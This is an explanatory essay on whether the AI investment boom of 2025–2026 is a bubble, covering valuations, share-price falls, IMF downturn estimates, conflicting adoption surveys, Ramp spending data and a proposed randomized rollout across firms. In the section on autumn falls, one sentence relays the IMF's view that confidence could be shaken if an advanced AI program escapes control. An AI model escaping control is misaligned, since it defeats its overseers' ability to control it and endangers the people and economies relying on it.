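Share prices of firms with new technologies can also soar and crash when investors make the best possible use of what they know. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and investors require a 10% return. Its payments will then grow by either 0% or 8% a year, with equal chances. The share is worth $50 in the first case and $250 in the second, so a fair price is $150. If investors later learn that growth will be 4%, the average they had expected, the share's value falls by 44% to $83, even though they had priced it correctly before.

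Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, add a second reason. While a technology is small, investors can spread the risk of its failure across many other investments. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would hurt all their investments, so they demand a higher return. This can make share prices fall just as the technology succeeds. In hindsight this looks like a bubble, but investors could not have predicted the fall. Wachter and Wachter also find that if AI came to dominate the economy, investors with moderate risk aversion would want about 3 percentage points a year more from shares, compared with safe bonds.

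Past booms give some idea of how likely a crash is. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) studied American industries whose shares had gained at least 100% in two years, both in total and relative to the market. In 21 of the 40 cases between 1926 and 2014, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. But average returns after these rises were not unusually low, because some of the other industries kept climbing. If half the industries fell by 40% and the rest rose by 60%, for example, the average would be a gain of 10%.

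An investor who sold each industry's shares after they rose sharply would thus have avoided many crashes without earning more on average. But Greenwood and colleagues found that a crash was more likely when certain warning signs were present, including heavy sales of new shares. Anthropic's November share sale, which raised nearly $120 billion, would be one such sign.

### Inflated prices or inflated earnings?

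Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (July 2026) compared the rise in AI shares with the profits AI might produce. AI-related companies had gained about $27 trillion in market value since November 2022, compared with a gain of $19 trillion as of seven months earlier. The bank's baseline estimate of the present value of American companies' future income from AI was about $9 trillion.

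The researchers, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, note that some of the $27 trillion comes from businesses other than AI, especially at the hyperscalers. But even half of that total would be 1.5 times the baseline. To close the gap, AI would have to spread faster or raise productivity more than the bank assumes, or the companies that sell it would have to keep a larger share of the gains. Wilson and Chang find the last of these most credible, but Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create is a reason to doubt it.

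AI shares look less expensive when compared with current earnings. John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, found in March that the price-earnings ratio of big technology companies had been falling since about October 2025 and was at its lowest since the pandemic. He told Fortune that the bubble had already burst by that measure (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). However, he suspected that the earnings themselves were still in a rarer kind of bubble.

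A price-earnings ratio can't detect a bubble in earnings. If a chip maker earns $10 a share and its shares cost $200, the ratio is 20, which looks reasonable for a growing company. But if half of the earnings come from a rush of orders that will soon end, the ratio of price to lasting earnings is 40.

Accounting rules help inflate the industry's earnings during a boom. When a chip maker sells chips for $100 million that cost $25 million to make, it records a gross profit of $75 million at once. The buyer spreads its $100 million cost over six years, at about $17 million a year. Together the two companies report $58 million of extra profit in the first year, even if no customer ever pays to use the chips. The buyer reports the rest of the cost over the next five years, when investors may be less enthusiastic.

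Wilson and Chang share this worry. They say the investment boom generates a substantial part of the profits that support today's prices, and that investors may be overestimating how long those profits will last beyond the next two or three years. They disagree with Higgins mainly about prices, since Goldman Sachs still considered American shares expensive by historical standards in July.

Wilson and Chang also looked for four warning signs from the late 1990s: unusually high investment, falling profit margins, rising corporate borrowing and a widening current account deficit. They found only unusually high investment. Borrowing would be harder to dismiss now, because Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter and the hyperscalers have moved rapidly into the bond market.

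### What the autumn falls can show

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5% to 24,315. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Neither fall reached the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash.

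Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported three worries behind the fall on 5 November. Each affects a different part of a share's value.

| Reported worry | Effect on the value of shares | Does it mean AI is less useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Investors require a higher return, and some companies can't borrow to build | No |
| Returns on AI spending | Investors expect less cash | Perhaps, or competition may be passing the value to users |
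| Slower data centre construction after the Democrats' midterm victory | Companies sell fewer chips and collect some revenue later | No |

A change in financing conditions alone could explain a fall of this size. If investors required a return of 9.7% a year instead of 9%, the $100 share from the earlier example would be worth $88, even if they expected the same payments. If political opposition delayed all the payments by a year, the share would lose about 8% of its value. But opposition to new data centres could help the owners of existing ones by allowing them to charge higher rents.

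Chip shares and CoreWeave's bonds had also fallen in mid-October as investors worried about borrowing costs and the profitability of AI developers, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). Two Australian data centre companies suspended plans to sell shares to the public. Such explanations for price moves deserve some caution, because journalists usually have to infer investors' reasons afterwards.

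The size of the swings is better evidence that prices no longer matched expected cash. For the hypothetical developer whose share is worth 150 in the profitable case and 40 otherwise, a price drop of a quarter from 106 would mean that the chance of success had fallen from 60% to 36%. Investors rarely learn enough in two months to justify such a large change. Anthropic's shares rose 62% in less than two weeks, though the company published no new accounts in that time. Swings like these show that some prices were wrong, but not whether they were too high in October or too low in November.

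The falls also didn't affect every AI company. Shares in Anthropic, the industry's leading developer, hit a record in early December, while chip shares were still falling. That would be unlikely if a single bubble covering the whole industry had burst. This fits Wang and Chen's view that investors should judge each part of the industry separately.

A share price covers only the cash that shareholders expect to receive, so neither the falls nor the earlier rises measure the economic value of AI. In the competitive case, AI developers' shares fall while their users gain. In a chip shortage, chip makers' shares rise because AI companies have to pay more for compute. Investors could even be frightened by AI that is too powerful. 凤凰网 reports that the IMF thinks the market's confidence in AI could be shaken if an advanced AI program escapes control or is used in a devastating cyberattack.

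### How much damage could a correction do?

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, estimates what would happen to the world economy if the AI boom ended badly, but news reports of the estimate differ. According to *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济* (葛, 2026), a retreat from AI investment would lower world GDP by up to 0.4 percentage points by 2028, investment by up to 1.3 points and consumption by up to 0.6 points. 凤凰网, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 points lower.

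The two figures are unlikely to describe the same scenario, since losing 1.3 points of growth in one year would normally leave GDP about 1.3% lower. One report may have given the investment figure as the growth figure, or the larger number may belong to a more severe scenario. With world output at about $111 trillion a year, the two estimates come to about $0.4 trillion and $1.4 trillion. The smaller one matches the IMF's estimate, repeated in January, that a moderate fall in AI shares, with tighter credit, would reduce world growth by 0.4%.

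In its main forecast, the IMF expects world growth to rise from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027, even though it already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If growth in 2028 would otherwise be similar, the world economy would still grow by about 2% even under the larger estimate. The title of Landymore's *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (2026) is therefore more alarming than either figure. The IMF also stressed that the scenario was not a forecast, and did not say how likely it was.

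A smaller fall in share prices than in the dot-com crash could still do similar harm. The IMF estimated in January that American shares were overvalued by about half as much as during the dot-com bubble. But the American stock market is now worth 226% of the country's annual output, compared with 132% in 2001. If share prices fell by half the percentage they did in the dot-com crash, the loss of wealth relative to output would therefore be about 86% as large.

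Asia's richer economies would probably suffer most. Their share prices move closely with AI shares, and hardware sales have lifted their exports (South Korea's were up more than 80% in the year to September). Share prices in Britain and the euro area are less sensitive to AI, but 葛 reports that even investors in such markets bought many more shares in America's AI giants between 2022 and 2026.

Governments would also find it harder to help than in earlier crises. In January the IMF said central banks would need to cut interest rates quickly if demand slumped. By October its deputy director for capital markets, Athanasios Vamvakidis, was warning investors not to count on a rescue. He told Yicai that governments have little room to borrow more and that central banks will concentrate on controlling inflation unless the shock pushes prices down.

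## Which adoption data would settle the question?

Three kinds of data would help show whether the investment in data centres will pay off: how much firms spend on AI per worker, whether they keep paying when prices rise, and whether firms that get AI early do better than similar firms that get it later. The third would need a trial with thousands of firms. Counting AI users can't show whether the investment will pay off, because a firm that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends $20 million.

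### Why counts of AI users disagree

Recent estimates of AI adoption range from a quarter to nine-tenths. Two cover American firms. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles a fortnightly survey by the US Census Bureau, and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) analyses payments through Ramp, which issues business cards. Three cover American workers. Bick, Blandin and Deming publish a quarterly survey in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup poll, and The Washington Times (2026) reports a Federal Reserve household survey. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports a McKinsey survey that asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about their organisations.

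| Source | Date | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Late October 2026 | A firm that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
| Ramp | October 2026 | A Ramp customer that paid for AI that month | 56.8% |
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | A respondent whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Bick and colleagues | Second quarter of 2026 | A worker who uses generative AI for the job | 45.2% |
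| Gallup | February 2026 | An employee who uses AI at work at all | 50% |
| Federal Reserve | October 2025 | A worker who used generative AI on the job | 25% |

Firm size accounts for some of the disagreement. Suppose nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI, and a tenth firm with 910 employees does. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work at a firm that does. The second figure would still be 91% if only three people at the large firm had ever used a chatbot.

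In late 2025 the Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, while an Atlanta Fed survey of executives implied that 78% of workers were at firms that used it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks the main reason for the gap is probably that the surveys count different things and sample different firms. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Bureau's own answers by employment and gets only 32%, which closes about a quarter of the gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as who answers. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to say they use AI, and that people answering the Census Bureau may leave out trivial uses. About a tenth of the Bureau's respondents say they don't know.

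The wording of the survey question also affects reported adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements would have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. In manufacturing, the reported share rose by 159% between the two versions. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that it did so because of an executive order. This change seems to have made little difference, since the reported share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%.

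FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's count leaves out free tools and AI built into other software. Those omissions should make the count lower than the Census figure, but it is more than twice as high, so Ramp's customers are probably much keener on technology than the average firm.

Most employees who use AI at work don't use it every day. In Gallup's poll, 50% of employees used AI at work, but only 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% every day.

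AI developers also publish reports based on their users' conversations. The Economist notes that OpenAI's data show people at work mostly asking for information or help with writing, while Claude's users mainly want code. Neither developer can see its rivals' customers or the workers who don't use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) adds that chat logs tend to classify too many conversations as generic activities. If a lawyer and an estate agent each ask a chatbot to shorten a letter, the log may record both requests as editing and miss their occupations.

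### Why the share of firms using AI cannot settle the matter

Customers outside the industry spend perhaps $95 billion to $150 billion a year on AI. They would have to spend about $1.1 trillion a year, 7 to 12 times as much, to repay the investment made up to the end of 2026. If every Ramp customer that doesn't pay for AI started to, the number of paying customers would rise by only 76%, so most of the growth has to come from firms that already use it.

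High adoption also fits all three cases. In the competitive case, nearly every firm would use AI because it was cheap, and in the shortfall case, most firms might keep a few subscriptions they rarely used.

A firm's decision to adopt AI is also weak evidence of what it will gain. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans with what happened later. Firms had become good at predicting whether they would use AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% did. But early adopters' reasons for using it did not consistently match how their industries fared afterwards.

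Monthly changes are even less informative. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that adoption had stalled at 45% in November 2025 and asked whether the bubble was popping. By October 2026 the figure was almost 12 points higher. Ramp now focuses on spending per employee instead, because it expects the share of businesses using AI to approach 100% (Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*).

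### Hours and depth of use

Bick and colleagues also ask how much of the working week involves AI. In the second quarter of 2026, workers used generative AI for 6.3% of their work hours and saved 2.2% of their work hours by doing so, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* In a 40-hour week, that is about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI.

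Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, measure savings by asking users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, with answers from less than one hour to more than four. The question counts work that people do only because AI makes it quick, a weakness METR also found in its own survey. Poleg notes in *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It* that people may err in either direction, by overlooking small savings or by crediting AI with time they would have saved anyway.

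If saved time is worth what employers pay for it, the 2.2% saving is worth $2,200 a year for an employee who costs $100,000. The median Ramp customer spends about $196 a year per employee on AI. Either employers are keeping most of a very large benefit, as they would in the competitive case, or most of the saved time is worth less than what they pay employees for it. We can't tell which from survey answers about hours.

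AI use is also spread thinly. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks (St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026)).

Weekend use gives a rough idea of how much AI does on its own. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of a week's tokens. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sunday's share of business use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. People still seem to start most of the work. However, Sunday use may have grown more slowly than weekday use rather than fallen, and an agent that answers customers will be busiest when they are. If repayment depends on AI doing whole jobs, the low Sunday share is a bad sign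 for the profitable case.

### Spending per worker

Ramp's spending figures show how far the typical firm is from the heaviest users.

| Ramp customers, October 2026 | Monthly AI spending per employee | Workers needed at that rate to provide $1.1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | 5.6 billion |
| Top 10% | $801 | 114 million |
| Top 1% | $10,200 | 9 million |

The profitable case would therefore hold if a little over 100 million workers used AI as heavily as those in the top 10% do now, even if not every firm behaved like the top 1%. But Kharazian finds that spending in the middle is growing slowly and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. Many of these are venture-backed technology and finance companies, so investors may be funding part of that revenue, and a fall in start-up funding could cut AI sales even if the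 tools worked well.

Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, the best sign so far that heavy use can spread beyond programming. But Kharazian warns that support work may suit the cheaper models.

Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65% in October, a pace of about 22% a year. To reach $1.1 trillion within two years, spending would have to grow by 9% to 11% every month. But one month's growth is weak evidence, because the figures can swing widely and be revised. Spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell by 9.7% in August to $7,205, then passed $10,000 in October. Late transactions raised the July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000 (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026).

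No official series could replace Ramp's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* reports that the Census Bureau planned to drop a question about software spending from its annual business survey, and asks the Bureau to keep the question and add one about AI. Collecting official figures on AI spending by firm size would be the cheapest way to improve the evidence.

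### Renewals and price rises

Renewals are better evidence of value than first purchases, because a firm may buy a trial out of curiosity but knows what it got when it renews. AI developers publish little about renewals. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, but such a figure is possible even if many customers leave. If ten customers each pay $100, and nine leave while the tenth increases its spending to $9,000, net retention is 900%.

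The missing figures are the share of each year's new customers who still pay twelve months later and how much those customers then spend. Trials that never led to a contract should be excluded or reported separately. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, so many customers never formally renew, which makes continued spending a better test than contract renewal.

Spending that continues after a price rise is even stronger evidence. Suppose 100 firms pay $20 per worker and the price rises to $30. If 80 stay, those 80 value the product at $30 or more, and the seller's revenue rises by a fifth. If most leave for a rival that charges $15, AI may be just as useful, but the seller can't keep the value. If they leave and buy nothing instead, the product probably wasn't worth $20 to them for long.

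Sellers have mostly been cutting prices, which tests something different. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and the end of the summer, and Kharazian reports a further 21% drop in one month this autumn. If token spending rose by 1% or 2% in that month, customers used nearly 30% more tokens for almost the same money, as we would expect in the competitive case. Part of the fall in price comes from customers choosing cheaper models, and some businesses have told Ramp they now make those models the default for all staff.

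### A random rollout across thousands of firms

Firms that buy AI differ from firms that don't. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) linked Ramp's spending records to workforce data for more than 21,000 firms and found that employment grew by 10% at firms that adopted AI. AI may have helped them expand, but a firm that is already growing has more money and more reason to try new tools.

Assigning AI access by lottery would remove that doubt. The best feasible study would recruit about 4,000 firms and randomly divide them into four groups. The first group would immediately get paid access to leading models and help with reorganising work, and the others would get the same one, two and three years later. Every firm would eventually get AI, which should make recruitment easier. Researchers would track profit and output per worker through tax and payroll records rather than managers' opinions.

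After two years, they would compare the two groups that had AI with the two still waiting. Suppose output per worker (before the AI bill) rises from $150,000 to $159,000 in the first two groups and from $150,000 to $156,000 in the others:

Effect = ($159,000 − $150,000) − ($156,000 − $150,000) = $3,000, or 2%

The subtraction removes the effects of inflation, a recession or anything else that affects all the firms. If AI costs $1,200 per worker, $1,800 remains for profits, wages or lower prices. Researchers should compare each group only with firms that are still waiting to start. If gains build up over time, firms that started earlier are still improving, so comparing a newcomer with them would understate its gains.

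The comparison has to include firms that received AI and ignored it, since leaving them out would again let differences between keen and reluctant firms distort the result. Some waiting firms would also buy AI themselves. If 90% of the early firms and 40% of the waiting firms use it heavily, the lottery has changed AI use at only half of the firms. The effect on those firms is then the 2% difference between the groups divided by 0.5, or 4%.

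The number of firms needed depends on how small an effect researchers want to detect:

Firms needed = 31.4 × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the effect and σ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of changes in output per worker across firms. The constant 31.4 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when half of the firms have AI. The table assumes that σ is 20%.

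| True effect on output per worker | Firms needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6%, the gain implied by executives' answers for 2025 | about 35,000 |
| 1.8%, the gain they expected for 2026 | about 3,900 |
| 5% | about 500 |

By these numbers, earlier trials were too small to settle the question. The Kenyan trial had 640 entrepreneurs, enough to reliably detect only effects above about 4.4%. The true threshold was probably higher, because sales vary more at very small businesses. If the lottery changes behaviour at only half of the firms, the required number of firms quadruples. A study of profit would need even more firms, because profit varies more than output.

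Finding the firms is possible, since the Census Bureau's survey draws on 1.2 million and Ramp's index covers more than 85,000. At $100 per worker a month, AI for 4,000 firms with an average of 50 workers would cost about $180 million in the first two years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend that much on capex about every two hours.

Two additions would make the study more useful. To test whether the economy gains, it could offer AI to businesses such as estate agents in whole towns chosen at random, and check whether rivals without AI lose the sales that firms with AI gain. It could also offer renewals at random prices, perhaps $50, $100 or $200 per worker, while leaving firms free to switch suppliers, which would show how much of the gain a seller could keep.

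### Ten indicators

The thresholds in this table are judgements, not published forecasts, and apply to the end of 2027.

| Indicator and publisher | Latest value | Profitable case | Competitive case | Shortfall case | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI (Bick and colleagues) | 6.3% | 12% or more | 12% or more | Below 8% | It misses agents that work unattended |
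| Sunday's share of business tokens (Ramp) | 6.3% | 10% or more | 10% or more | About 6% | Staff may start agents on weekdays |
| Median monthly AI spending per employee (Ramp) | $16.32 | $50 or more | Below $30, with token use growing fast | Below $20, with little growth in tokens | Ramp's customers are not typical |
| Share of developers' business revenue from the top 1% of firms (Ramp) | 80% | Below 60%, with revenue rising | Below 60%, with revenue flat | 80% or more | It also falls if the biggest customers cut back |
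| Monthly growth in AI spending (Ramp) | 1.65% | 8% or more | 0% to 3%, with token use growing fast | Below zero | Single months are erratic |
| Net revenue retention (Anthropic) | About 900% | 150% or more | About 100%, with use rising | Below 90% | It hides customers who leave |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue (Anthropic) | −4% over nine months | 20% or more | About zero, with use rising | A large loss, with use falling | Cutting research would raise it for a while |
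| Productivity gain implied by executives' answers (Baslandze and colleagues) | 0.6% for 2025 | 1.8% or more | 1.8% or more | 0.6% or less | Firms may be taking sales from rivals |
| US consumer surplus (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues) | $172 billion a year in March 2026, and $183 billion by July according to Nguyen | Rises more slowly than developers' revenue | Rises faster than developers' revenue | Flat or falling | Nobody in the survey has to give up AI |
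| Output per worker in a random rollout (no publisher yet) | None | Up 3%, and most firms renew at full price | Up 3%, but most firms switch to cheaper models | Up less than 1% | Waiting firms may buy AI anyway |

Anthropic's retention is far above the threshold for the profitable case, but Ramp's October figures on spending and prices fit the competitive case. Timing may explain the conflict, because Anthropic's figure covers a year that included the company's fastest growth, while Ramp's figures cover the most recent month. If so, Anthropic's retention should fall steeply in the next few quarters.

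### How far should one result move an investor?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Imagine 200 possible futures, of which 100 belong to the profitable case and 100 to the shortfall case, so the odds are even. A rollout finds that AI raises output per worker by 3%. Suppose that would happen in 60 of the profitable futures and 20 of the shortfall ones, making it three times as likely in the profitable case. Of the 80 futures that fit the result, 60 are profitable, so the probability of the profitable case rises from 50% to 75%. In general,

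New odds = old odds × (chance of the result in one case / chance of it in the other)

Here the new odds are 1 × 3, or three to one.

Rapid revenue growth is weaker evidence, because trial spending can produce it too. If 1,000 firms each spend $100,000 on a pilot this year and 4,000 others do the same next year, revenue quadruples even if no firm renews. If rapid growth would occur in 90 of the profitable futures and 60 of the shortfall ones, seeing it raises the probability of the profitable case only to 60%.

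A rollout alone can't identify the competitive case, because it would show the same gain in output whether sellers or users kept the money. Renewals at full price can show which of them did. The probabilities of each result in this example are again judgements.

| | Profitable | Competitive | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that output rises by 3% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
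| Probability after that result | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Chance that most firms renew at full price | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability after both results | 69% | 23% | 8% |

An investor can multiply the evidence like this only if each result adds new information. Nvidia's sales, the hyperscalers' capex and Anthropic's purchase commitments can all come from one forecast of demand, so an investor who counted them as three separate signs of success would be far too confident.

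### Which answers could come within a year?

By the autumn of 2027, Anthropic could report how many of the firms that first bought Claude in the summer of 2026 were still paying a year later. Ramp's monthly figures should show whether heavy spending has spread beyond engineering teams and venture-backed companies. Repeating the executive survey could show whether the gains expected for 2026 occurred. A developer could also learn within months how customers respond to a price rise by testing different prices on randomly chosen groups.

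It will take longer to find out whether reorganised firms become more productive, since a rollout that began in 2027 would have its first two-year results in 2029. Nobody can know whether developers will keep their margins without a compute shortage until the shortage ends, and chip rents should show when it has. The five-year earnings of a chip bought in 2026 will be known only in 2031. Anthropic contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it will have to commit to much of its capacity for 2029 and 2030 before the rollout's first two-year results are in.
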